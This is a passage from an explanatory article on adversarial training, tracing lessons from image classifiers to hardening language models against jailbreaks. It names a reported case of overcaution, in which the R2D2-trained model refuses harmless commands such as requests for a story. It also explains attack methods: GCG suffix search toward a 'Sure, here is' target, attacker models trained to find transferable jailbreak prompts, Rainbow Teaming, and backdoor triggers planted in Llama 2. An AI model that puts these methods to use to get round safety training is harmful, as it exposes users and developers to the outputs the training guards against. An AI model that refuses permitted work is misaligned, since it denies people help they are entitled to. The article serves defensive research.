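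Then Tramèr and colleagues added a small random step before the same attack, and the error rate rose to 64.8%. Training had made the loss bend sharply around each image, so the gradient at the image pointed in a direction that didn't help the attack. The random step moved the attack away from the sharp bend to a point where the gradient was useful again. Researchers call this hiding of useful gradients *gradient masking*.

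Two other findings support the diagnosis. On the trained classifier, two gradient steps caused 58.3% errors, but a random step followed by one gradient step caused more, so the gradient at the image was less useful than a random direction. Perturbations computed on the trained classifier were also weak, even against undefended classifiers. They caused 31.1% errors on one such classifier, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on the ordinary version of the trained classifier.

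A 2014 result had hinted at this. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network misread 17.9% of digits under attacks computed on the network itself, but 19.6% under attacks reused from the older, undefended network. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, so when reused attacks work better, the direct attack is probably too weak.

Gradient masking is possible because a classifier's weights determine both how it responds to an attack and which attack the search finds. Tramèr and colleagues tried to separate these effects by computing some of the training attacks on other classifiers whose weights never changed, a method they called *ensemble adversarial training*. They then tested the result with attacks computed on further classifiers that were not used in training. The worst error rate fell from 40.8% to 34.0% when training used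 two extra classifiers and to 33.4% with three, while the error rate on unaltered images rose from 22.0% to 23.6% and 24.2%, respectively.

The method did little against an attacker who had the classifier's weights, and error rates under the stronger direct attacks stayed about the same as before. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that robustness to the training attacks extends to a future attack if it is not much stronger, on average, than the training attacks. A developer cannot check that condition in advance.

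A 2017 competition showed that a classifier's average accuracy across attacks can be far higher than its accuracy against the worst one. An ensemble-trained classifier came first out of 70 entries in the opening round, and most of the top final entries built on it. The overall winner averaged 95.3% accuracy across all the submitted attacks, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% in the worst case. Another entry never fell below 53.6%. If attackers can choose their method, the winner's worst-case accuracy is more relevant than its average.

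Something similar could happen with prompts. Suppose a developer trains a model against a generator that uses gradients, and the generator's success rate drops to zero. The model may have learned to refuse harmful requests, or its gradients may have become useless to that generator. In the second case, a person typing ordinary sentences might still get the model to comply. Testing the model with attacks developed on other models, or with attacks that don't use gradients, can help show which happened.

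### Resistance to one kind of change and not another

Even a strong search covers only the perturbations in the set S. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested perturbations outside it. They trained 48 classifiers on a 100-class part of ImageNet and attacked them in eight ways. Six of the attacks, including simulated fog, simulated snow and a warping of the image, served as the unfamiliar ones. On their scale, a score of 100 means that a classifier is roughly as robust to an attack as the best classifier trained against that attack.

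| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on L∞ attacks | Average score on six unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit of 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit of 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |

Moderate adversarial training improved resistance even to attacks it had not included. But raising the limit from 4 to 16 improved resistance to the training attack and reduced resistance to the others. A researcher who tested only with the training attack would therefore have picked the classifier that was weaker against other attacks.

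Adding a second training attack didn't solve this. The best classifier trained with an L2 limit, which restricts the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel, averaged 50.7 on the unfamiliar attacks. Training on L2 and L∞ attacks together took twice as much computing power and averaged 50.9. Kang and colleagues also tried methods that use no adversarial images. In a separate comparison, randomly mixing simple alterations like those a photographer might apply raised the average from 13.2 to 23.2. This was a smaller gain than adversarial training gave, but it didn't reduce ordinary accuracy.

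*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows why resistance to one attack can conflict with resistance to another. Suppose a classifier can use one strong clue or many weak ones. If it relies on the strong clue, it survives tiny changes to everything, but an attacker can fool it by overwriting that clue. Overwriting a single clue does little harm to a classifier that relies on the weak ones, but a tiny shift in all of them at once will fool it. The paper proves that in a simple setting of this kind, no classifier can do better than a coin toss on average across the two attacks.

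The conflict was milder on real images, which are far more complicated. Training against several kinds of attack at once usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each separately. The exception was MNIST, where a network trained against three kinds of pixel change scored only 52% under attacks that use no gradients. Gradient masking had made it seem more robust, even though the training attacks used many steps. Training against a strong gradient-based search therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will avoid gradient masking.

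### Overfitting, data and the position today

Adversarially trained classifiers can also overfit in a slower way, called *robust overfitting*. Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. This can happen even when the search for attacks works well, because the classifier has memorised too much about its training images.

More data should help, and robust classifiers seem to need a lot of it. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning requires a large number of examples, and gives this as one reason why current adversarial training of language models generalizes poorly. But adding ordinary data is not enough. In Kang and colleagues' tests, training a classifier on about a billion images raised its average score on unfamiliar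 attacks only from 13.4 to 19.0.

The accuracy figures above come from work published between 2014 and 2020, so they don't show how robust the best classifiers are now. Researchers are still working on the underlying failures, however. Lin's (2025) University of Sydney doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes catastrophic overfitting as an obstacle to low-compute adversarial training. Lin traces it to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let a network withstand the training attack without becoming robust, and disrupts them by perturbing the network's weights during training. Lin also argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve the network memorising particular training patterns too thoroughly.

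### What does not carry over

A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after a small change to its pixels, so the developer already knows the correct answer for every adversarial image. Rewording a prompt, however, can change the request. A search that starts from a request for help with killing a person might produce a question about killing a frozen computer program, which the model should answer. If the developer pairs that question with a refusal, the model learns to refuse harmless questions.

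Hu and colleagues describe the difference as one between label invariance and output safety. An image classifier should give the same answer when its input changes slightly, while a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, even if the prompt's meaning has changed. This definition removes the need to compare the meanings of prompts, but it depends on somebody being able to recognise harmful output.

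Text also has no obvious equivalent of ε, the limit on pixel changes. Two prompts can share no words and ask for the same thing, while adding the word "not" can reverse a request. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may refuse an elaborately optimised string and then answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. A search limited to small edits would miss those prompts, but searching every possible rewording would be impractical. Developers have to set a limit somewhere in between, and attackers have no reason to stay within it. Kang and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar attacks are therefore probably a better guide to language models than the accuracy figures for a fixed pixel limit.

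Text is also harder to search than images, even though the number of possibilities can be far smaller. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of 8 in either direction allows 17 settings for each, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed images. But pixel values can change gradually, so the gradient shows which way to change them, whereas a prompt can't be moved 3% of the way from "cat" to "dog". Developers can perturb the numbers that represent the words inside the model, but the result usually matches no text that a person could type. The reassuring finding that 100,000 searches of an image all end at similar losses gives no reason to expect the same of prompts.

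Checking whether an image attack worked takes no judgement, since the label is either right or wrong. An attack on a language model produces free text, and a judge has to decide whether it is harmful. The search then looks for prompts whose responses the judge flags as harmful. Even if every response is safe, it will keep the few prompts whose responses the judge flags by mistake.

The classifiers in these experiments had to label every image, however suspicious it looked, but a language model can decline to answer. It doesn't need to work out exactly what a garbled prompt means, as long as it recognises that answering could be harmful. Being able to refuse makes robustness easier to achieve but also easier to fake, because a model that refuses anything unusual will pass most tests that contain only attacks.

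Part of the analogy holds directly for models that accept images as well as text. An attacker can leave the words alone and adjust the pixels of an attached image, so gradients and limits on pixel changes apply again. Lin studied these attacks and found that they often fail when reused on a different model, because they rely on features specific to the model used to create them. Lin's thesis also proposes a way to make them transfer better.

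## How are worst-case prompts found?

Developers can only approximate the inner maximisation. They pick a measure that tends to rise when the model misbehaves, search for prompts that raise it, and stop when the budget runs out. The table compares four common kinds of search.

| Search | Objective | Access to the target model | Main cost | Readability | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token search | Make a chosen compliant opening more probable | Weights | Thousands of model evaluations per prompt | Usually gibberish | Many strings, but one type of attack |
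| Attacker model trained by reinforcement learning | Raise the judge's average score | Responses only | Days of training, after which new prompts cost little | Usually readable | Often collapses to a few prompts |
| Attacker model trained to sample in proportion to reward | Write each prompt about as often as its reward warrants | Responses only | Days of training, after which new prompts cost little | Usually readable | High if well tuned |
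| Archive search | Find the most harmful prompt for each cell of a grid | Responses only | Several language-model calls per attempt | Readable | Depends on the grid |

### Searching token by token

The best-known token search is *greedy coordinate gradient*, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a suffix, typically 20 tokens long, to a harmful request and keeps changing the suffix until the model is likely to start complying. There are countless ways to write a harmful response, so GCG aims for one fixed opening, the *target string*. This is usually something like "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. If r is the request, s the suffix and t the target string, the search tries to minimise

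L_target(s) = −ln p(t | r + s),

where r + s is the request followed by the suffix. The method relies on the model carrying on once it has begun to comply.

A low target-string loss implies a high safety loss. Let p_safe be the total probability of all safe responses, and suppose that no safe response begins with the target string. Then p_safe can't exceed 1 − p(t), so

−ln p_safe ≥ −ln(1 − p(t)).

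If the search raises p(t) to 0.8, the safety loss is at least 1.61. But if p(t) stays at 0.01, the safety loss is only guaranteed to be at least 0.01, so the model might refuse or it might comply in different words. A failed token search is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

The search is slow because tokens are discrete. The attacker has to replace a token outright, and the gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of such a large change. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about two million possible single-token replacements at each step. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, runs the model on a random sample of them, and keeps the one with the lowest loss before starting the next step.

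Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Zou and colleagues had a budget of 513,000 model evaluations across two models.

GCG also requires the target model's weights. An attacker without them can compute a suffix on open-weight models and try it on the target, with mixed results. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attacks on 33 models and measured the share of test prompts that drew out the harmful behaviour. On one version of GPT-3.5, transferred suffixes succeeded 38.6% of the time, compared with 22.2% for plain requests. On one version of GPT-4, they made very little difference, succeeding 22.5% of the time compared with 20.9% for plain requests.

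The resulting strings are also easy to spot, so a model trained on them may learn only to refuse gibberish. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a language model finds a piece of text, and gibberish scores very high. Jain and colleagues built a filter that rejected any prompt with a higher perplexity than every plain request in a standard collection. It caught practically every GCG attack on five models, but also rejected about 6% of ordinary prompts. When they made the search also aim for fluent text, its success rate dropped quickly because it was hard for GCG to meet both goals at once.

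### An early negative result

Jain and colleagues also tried adversarial training in 2023, and it failed. Running GCG during training would have taken too much compute, so they used harmful prompts that people had written for Anthropic's red-teaming project. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, on ordinary instructions, and 20% of the time they drew a harmful prompt paired with a stock refusal instead. They also trained an already instruction-tuned model for 500 more steps on the same mixture.

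| Training | Harmful responses to plain requests | Harmful responses with a GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 95% | 96% |
| Instructions and harmful prompts from the start | 94% | 96% |
| Harmful prompts added afterwards | 89% | 95% |

A second version of the training also lowered the probability of the harmful response recorded in the dataset. The model then answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". Cutting the share of harmful prompts to 10% and then 5% didn't help, and the model answered almost everything by repeating a single token.

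These results barely test adversarial training, though they are sometimes read as evidence against it. The prompts came from a fixed list, and nobody had optimised them against the model. The training didn't teach the model to refuse even plain requests, which it still answered at least 89% of the time, so it's not surprising that GCG suffixes kept working. The experiment does suggest that a modest number of handwritten attacks is a poor substitute for a search.

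### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues made it practical to train against token search. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce a single prompt for a model with 7 billion weights on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Their method, *Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense* (R2D2), saves time by reusing old prompts. One training update changes the model only slightly, so a suffix that worked before the update is a good starting point for the next search.

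The procedure was as follows:

1. Create a pool of 180 test cases, each with a prompt and a target string.
2. Draw eight at random and improve each prompt with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the model's weights using the eight improved prompts and some ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool, so that the prompts don't all become variations on old ones.
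5. Stop after 500 updates.

Each update minimised the sum of three losses. For a prompt x with target string t, the first two were

L_away = −ln(1 − p(t | x)) and L_toward = −ln p(refusal | x),

where "refusal" is one fixed refusal sentence. The third was the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the conversations, which kept the model useful.

The away loss makes the target string less probable, and the toward loss makes the refusal more probable. The away loss equals the lower bound on the safety loss given earlier. The toward loss is an upper bound, because the fixed refusal is only one of many safe responses. So

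L_away ≤ −ln p_safe ≤ L_toward.

If trained with the away loss alone, the model could avoid the target string but still comply using different words. The toward loss rules this out on the training prompts, because the safety loss can't be high when the toward loss is low.

The procedure drew 4,000 test cases over 500 updates. At 20 minutes each, finding all of them from scratch would have taken about 1,300 hours on one processor. The entire R2D2 run, including the weight updates, took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. However, the search was less thorough. A test case that was never reset received about 110 search steps in total while the model was changing, whereas Zou and colleagues used 500 steps for one suffix.

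The trained model, based on Mistral 7B, was far more resistant to GCG than any other model in the comparison. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. In their detailed tables, they list 5.5% for all text requests and 6.3% for the test portion. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while Mistral's own instruction-tuned model scored 6.5.

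The benefit was much smaller against attacks that didn't resemble GCG. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request in ordinary words, succeeded on 59.1% of the test requests against Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base without R2D2, and on 47.8% against the R2D2 model. The success rate of TAP, a similar attack that explores several rewrites in a tree, fell only from 67.8% to 61.9%.

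Even these reductions probably overstate the effect of the search. Zephyr's developers hadn't trained it to refuse harmful requests, and it complied with 67.8% of them when asked directly. R2D2 reduced that to 15.0%. Some of its advantage over Zephyr must come from learning to refuse at all, which doesn't require adversarial prompts. A better control would have been the same model trained to refuse the same requests without adversarial suffixes. The comparison with Llama 2 is more informative, since Meta had already given that model extensive safety training.

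Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the 5.9%, since suffixes computed on other models never succeeded against R2D2. R2D2's resistance to suffixes therefore seems real, though narrow.

### Training on short suffixes

A longer suffix gives the attacker more tokens to work with, but it also takes more time and memory to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that developers can train on shorter suffixes than attackers might use. They argue that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M should be enough to resist suffixes of length M.

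The proof is about a one-layer *linear transformer*, a much simplified version of the network inside a language model. It reads N examples of a linear relationship, each consisting of a list of d numbers and an answer, and has to predict the answer for one more list. The attacker appends M more examples and can shift the list in each of them by a distance of up to ε. The error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer, averaged over tasks, under the worst such shift.

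Suppose training uses M_train appended examples and the later attack uses M_test. The main result is that the error is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴).

O(·) notation omits constant factors. Only the last term depends on the attack's length, and it stays the same if M_train grows in proportion to √M_test. So if the attack becomes four times as long, the training suffix only has to double.

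The square root appears because the attack length enters the bound differently in training and testing. In the more general theorem behind this result, the effect of an attack of length M grows with

ψ(M) = M² · Tr(Λ) / (N + M)²,

where Tr(Λ) measures how spread out the inputs are. The test attack contributes ψ(M_test) to the numerator, and the training attack contributes ψ(M_train)² to the denominator. When neither attack is much longer than the original N examples, the ratio behaves like N² · M_test² / M_train⁴, apart from factors that don't depend on the lengths.

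The proof needs several assumptions:

- Both suffix lengths are at most proportional to N.
- ε is proportional to √d, and the inputs' variance is bounded.
- The weights start from a particular arrangement and change continuously until training converges.
- Training minimises a *surrogate loss*, an upper bound on the true adversarial loss, because the true loss was too hard to analyse.

The result is also only an upper bound, and its first two terms don't shrink as the training suffix gets longer. It describes how the guarantee changes with suffix length, so a developer can't use it to conclude that 20 tokens will be enough for any particular chatbot.

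Fu and colleagues trained five open-weight chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests. The success rate of GCG attacks rose with √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths used in the attack and in training, with correlations above 0.7 on every model. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every setting. Training Vicuna-7B, one of the five models, took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes.

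The correlations are better evidence for the practical advice than for the square root. Attack success would probably also correlate with M_test / M_train, since under either formula longer training suffixes lower it and longer attack suffixes raise it. The pattern was less consistent for other suffix attacks, partly because training had already reduced the success of two of them to nearly zero.

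The result doesn't extend to attacks in general. Training on suffixes gave Vicuna-7B some protection against PAIR, which doesn't use them, but longer training suffixes didn't increase that protection. PAIR succeeded on 84% of requests to the original model, 42% after training with 20-token suffixes, and 55% after training with 50-token suffixes.

### Why attacker models repeat themselves

GCG has to start a new search for every request. A developer can instead train an attacker model once and have it write as many prompts as needed, in ordinary language and without the target model's weights. Developers usually train the attacker with reinforcement learning, using the judge's harmfulness score as the reward. Attackers trained this way tend to write repetitive prompts, as Perez and colleagues' attacker did.

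The repetition follows from the objective. Let π(x) be the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, and let r(x) be the average score the prompt earns. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise

J = Σ π(x) · r(x).

Suppose three quite different prompts score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. An attacker that uses them equally often averages 0.89, while one that uses only the first averages 0.90. Because the objective includes no reward for finding more than one weakness, the attacker can gain 0.01 by dropping two prompts that expose real weaknesses.

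Training can collapse even when several prompts are equally good. If z(x) is the attacker's logit for prompt x, then

dJ/dz(x) = π(x) · (r(x) − J).

Because of the factor π(x), the prompts that the attacker already writes most often tend to get the largest updates. If two prompts both score 0.2 above average, but the attacker writes one 50% of the time and the other 1% of the time, the first gets an update 50 times as large. An attacker can therefore settle on whichever successful prompt it happened to find early.

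Developers usually subtract a penalty when the attacker moves too far from π_ref, the language model it started as. This keeps the prompts readable. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal attacker has

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/λ).

In theory this attacker keeps some variety, but λ is hard to set. If two prompts score 0.90 and 0.85 and are equally likely under the original model, then with λ = 0.01 the attacker should generate the first about 148 times as often as the second. With λ = 1, it should generate them almost equally often, but a prompt that scores 0.90 gets only about 2.5 times the weight of one that scores zero, so most of the output will probably be harmless.

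### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, used a different training method, the *generative flow network* or GFlowNet. It trains the attacker to write each prompt with probability

π(x) = R(x) / Z,

where R(x) is the prompt's reward and Z is the sum of all the rewards. The three prompts that earned 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 would then each appear about a third of the time. The training loss for a prompt is

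(ln [Z · π(x) / R(x)])².

The loss reaches zero only when the attacker writes the prompt exactly as often as it should. Suppose the attacker should write a prompt 5% of the time but writes it 20% of the time. The loss is then (ln 4)² ≈ 1.9, so training makes the prompt less common, even though it works. Ordinary reinforcement learning would make the prompt more common as long as it scored above average.

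The reward rises with the judge's estimate that the target's responses are toxic and with how natural the prompt is. A setting called β controls how strongly the reward favours the most toxic results. If one prompt's toxicity score is twice another's, the attacker should write the first prompt twice as often as the second when β is 1, but 1,024 times as often when β is 0.1. A poor choice of β can therefore bring the collapse back.

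Sampling in proportion to reward gives the same ideal attacker as reinforcement learning with a penalty if R(x) is set to π_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/λ). In practice, the two approaches differ largely in how the attacker explores. Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet also learned from stored prompts and from deliberately more random samples, so a prompt could influence training after the attacker had stopped writing it.

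They added a second stage because the first was so sensitive to its settings. They collected every prompt from the first stage that was both toxic and natural enough, then went back to the original language model and trained it to imitate them, weighting each equally. With Llama-2-7b-chat as the target, the first stage took almost 42 hours and the second about two. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, took more than five days.

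The next experiment trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model, then tried 1,024 prompts from each on ten other models. The figures are the percentage of prompts that produced a toxic response, averaged over five runs.

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 0% on nine, 90.81% on Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with a bonus for novelty | 0% | 0% on all ten |
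| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.57% | 4.48% to 43.64% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.16% | 22.94% to 77.16% |
| No attacker training, with five example prompts | 18.31% | 7.71% to 27.31% |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate on its own target, 98.45%, but would have been nearly useless for training because it wrote almost the same prompt every time. That figure effectively counts one weakness about a thousand times. The novelty bonus led to varied prompts that never worked. The two-stage attacker had a success rate 13 percentage points lower than REINFORCE's on Gemma-2b-it, but found prompts that worked on all ten other models.

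Most of that success depended on the second stage. The first stage, which samples prompts in proportion to reward, worked better for collecting prompts than as a finished attacker. On Gemma-2b-it, the first stage alone did worse than a language model given just five examples. The stored prompts are also useful in adversarial training, where the target keeps changing, because a developer can rescore them on the updated model and repeat only the short second stage.

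Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse each attacker's prompts. The copy trained on the two-stage attacker's prompts was the most resistant to the other reinforcement-learning attackers, while none of the other copies could withstand the two-stage attacker. But the same classifier, Llama Guard, supplied the reward for the attackers and graded the finished models, so its mistakes could have affected both. For this reason, Mazeika and colleagues provide separate classifiers for search and evaluation.

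### Filling an archive

The variety of an attacker model's prompts depends on how its training goes. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) instead builds variety into the search. Its archive of prompts is a grid with ten categories of risk, such as criminal planning, along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role-play, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

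At each iteration, the program takes a prompt from the archive and picks a different cell, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style. If the rewrite is too similar to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise the target model responds, and a judge compares the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The cell then stores whichever prompt produced the more harmful response.

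Moving prompts between cells helps because a trick that works for one kind of request often works for another with slight edits. The method outperformed a version that wrote each prompt from scratch and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells.

After 2,000 iterations against Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92% of the prompts in the archive produced an unsafe response, according to GPT-4. The archive keeps only the best 100 prompts from about 2,000 tries, so this figure is not a success rate per attempt. The requests were also broad. When Samvelyan and colleagues aimed the same method at 100 specific harmful behaviours, with ten prompts for each, it succeeded on only seven behaviours according to a stricter judge, compared with at most four for PAIR.

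The grid alone doesn't guarantee variety. Without the filter for similar rewrites, 99% of the prompts succeeded, but a measure of how much their wording overlapped rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search had copied a few strong prompts into many cells. The grid also covers only the risks and styles that its designers listed, so it has no cell for a kind of attack they didn't think of. *RainbowPlus* (2025) also argues that keeping one prompt per cell limits variety and that comparing prompts in pairs takes a lot of computation. Samvelyan and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because language models agree with people more often when they compare two responses than when they score one.

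The prompts generally transferred better from safer models to less safe ones. Of the prompts found against Llama 2-chat 7B, 64% also worked on Mistral 7B, but only 1% of those found against Mistral worked on Llama 2. A developer who wants to improve a fairly safe model will therefore learn little from attacks on a less safe one, and has to search against the model they want to improve.

Samvelyan and colleagues generated 15 archives of adversarial prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B and fine-tuned the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them. On the 300 prompts in the other three, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked. The 0.3% is therefore the success rate for an attacker who reuses prompts found on the old model, not for one who can query the new model and run a new search.

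## Can the model be trained against numerical perturbations instead of prompts?

Yes, and it takes far less computation than searching for prompts. A *continuous attack* changes the numbers that represent the text inside the model, rather than the text itself. The altered inputs match no real prompt, but training against them still protects models from many real attacks. This protection is fairly dependable against optimised suffixes but much less so against reworded requests.

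### From tokens to vectors

A language model first converts each token into its *embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training. Llama 2 7B uses 4,096 numbers per token. Suppose a model used only two, with "cat" at (0.8, 0.3) and "dog" at (0.6, 0.7). The point (0.794, 0.312), 3% of the way from "cat" to "dog", matches no token, but the rest of the network can still take it as input.

Everything after this first step is smooth arithmetic, so software can calculate how a small change in each number would affect the probability of a harmful response. The attacker can then use projected gradient descent, as with pixels. Each step needs one gradient calculation, whereas a GCG step also requires testing hundreds of candidate replacements.

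### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, call their method CAT. It works like this:

1. Take a harmful request x, a harmful response t and a refusal r. The refusal is always the same short sentence.
2. Add a perturbation δ to the embeddings of x, with a separate list of changes for each token.
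3. Take ten steps of projected gradient descent to make t more probable, δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ ln p(t | x + δ)), keeping the change to each token within a length ε.
4. Update the weights using the perturbed request and some ordinary conversations.

Depending on the model, ε was between 5% and 30% of the average length of an embedding. The update lowers

L = −½ ln p(r | x + δ) + ½ ln p(t | x + δ) − ln p(answer | ordinary request).

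The first term moves the model towards the refusal and the second moves it away from the harmful response. The third keeps the model useful, as in R2D2. The training data contained seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.

CAT's loss differs from R2D2's mainly in the away term, which in R2D2 is −ln(1 − p(t)). If t is treated as a single option with one logit, the gradient of R2D2's term on that logit has size p(t), while CAT's has size 1 − p(t). Once the harmful response's probability is down to 1%, R2D2's term has almost no effect and CAT's gradient is 99 times as large. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's term and couldn't find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful. Their own term can keep lowering the harmful response's probability indefinitely, and models stopped answering harmless requests when it went too far, so they set a cut-off beyond which further reductions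 count for very little.

### CAPO, the preference-based variant

CAPO adapts a form of preference training to the same perturbed inputs. Let p₀ be the original model's probability on the unperturbed request. CAPO computes

h = ln [p(r | x + δ) / p₀(r | x)] − ln [p(t | x + δ) / p₀(t | x)]

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². The quantity h measures how much more the new model favours the refusal under attack than the original did without one. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the odds of the refusal against the harmful response should be e² ≈ 7.4 times as high as before.

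The loss rises again if h exceeds the target, so training doesn't push the model to refuse ever more strongly. This also keeps the new model close to the old one, so CAPO doesn't need the ordinary conversations.

### Results and cost

Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each attack succeeded, and the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm.

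| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
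| Zephyr 7B | Original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| Mistral 7B base | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |

(The paper's text gives 40% for PAIR against R2D2, while its table gives 60%.)

GCG's success rate fell sharply on every model, including Llama 2, where CAT cut it from 42.5% to 5%. PAIR's success rate fell less consistently, by 77.5 percentage points on Zephyr, 12.5 on Mistral and not at all on Phi-3-mini with CAT. CAPO stopped the other attacks on Phi-3-mini, but an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliant answers still succeeded on 17.5% of requests.

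The perturbations seem to be responsible for the gains against GCG. When the researchers trained Gemma and Phi-3-mini with the same preference loss but no perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points on one model and rose by 2.5 points on the other. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only four models, which makes the correlation less impressive than it sounds.

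The claimed reduction in computation is 299-fold. Xhonneux and colleagues count each forward or backward run of the model as one pass. By their count, R2D2 takes about 165.6 million passes, CAPO 552,960 and CAT 234,000. The 299-fold figure therefore applies to CAPO, and the reduction for CAT is about 708-fold.

Both figures are based on R2D2 running 2,000 updates with 32 adversarial prompts each, but Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates with eight prompts each. With the smaller numbers, R2D2 needs about a sixteenth as many passes, and the reductions shrink to roughly 19-fold for CAPO and 44-fold for CAT. These reductions are still large enough to make this kind of training practical for groups that lack the computing power for R2D2.

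### The chat template and R2D2

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers had been measuring usefulness. Chat models are built to receive each message inside a *chat template*, fixed markers that show who is speaking. Researchers used the template when they tested safety but left it out of common knowledge tests such as MMLU. Some of these tests only compare the probabilities of possible answers, so a model can score well on questions it would refuse to answer in a conversation.

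With the template on, R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the 40 harmless requests. These asked for things like a story, but the researchers had worded them as commands, like the harmful requests in the training data. R2D2 had partly learned to refuse that style of sentence. It would refuse to tell a story when ordered to but agree when asked politely, and asking politely could also get it to explain how to build a bomb. This sensitivity to wording may be why the problem hadn't shown up in its score on MT-Bench, even though MT-Bench uses the template.

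The criticism is fair, but it partly applies to CAT too. On 5,700 MMLU questions with the template on, R2D2 refused 308 and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. CAT's big advantage is on the commands that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote to expose R2D2.

### Perturbing deeper layers

A developer can also perturb the *activations*, the numbers that the model computes in its later layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes these layers as where the network processes abstract features. The hope is that one change there can replace many different prompts. This is a practical version of Christiano's proposal to let the adversary alter the model's internal computation.

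Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used untargeted perturbations, which raise the loss on good behaviour without aiming at any particular bad response. On images, their classifiers resisted 18 unfamiliar attacks better than classifiers trained on perturbed pixels. They also trained models on Redwood Research's injury data and tested them on the contractors' handwritten attacks. Perturbing the third layer improved their combined measure of ordinary and adversarial performance only about 1% more than perturbing the embeddings did.

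Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, but they did plant trigger words in Llama 2 that made it produce nonsense. Worryingly, further training strengthened the model's response to the triggers under some settings. This happened with perturbed embeddings, perturbed activations and even random noise.

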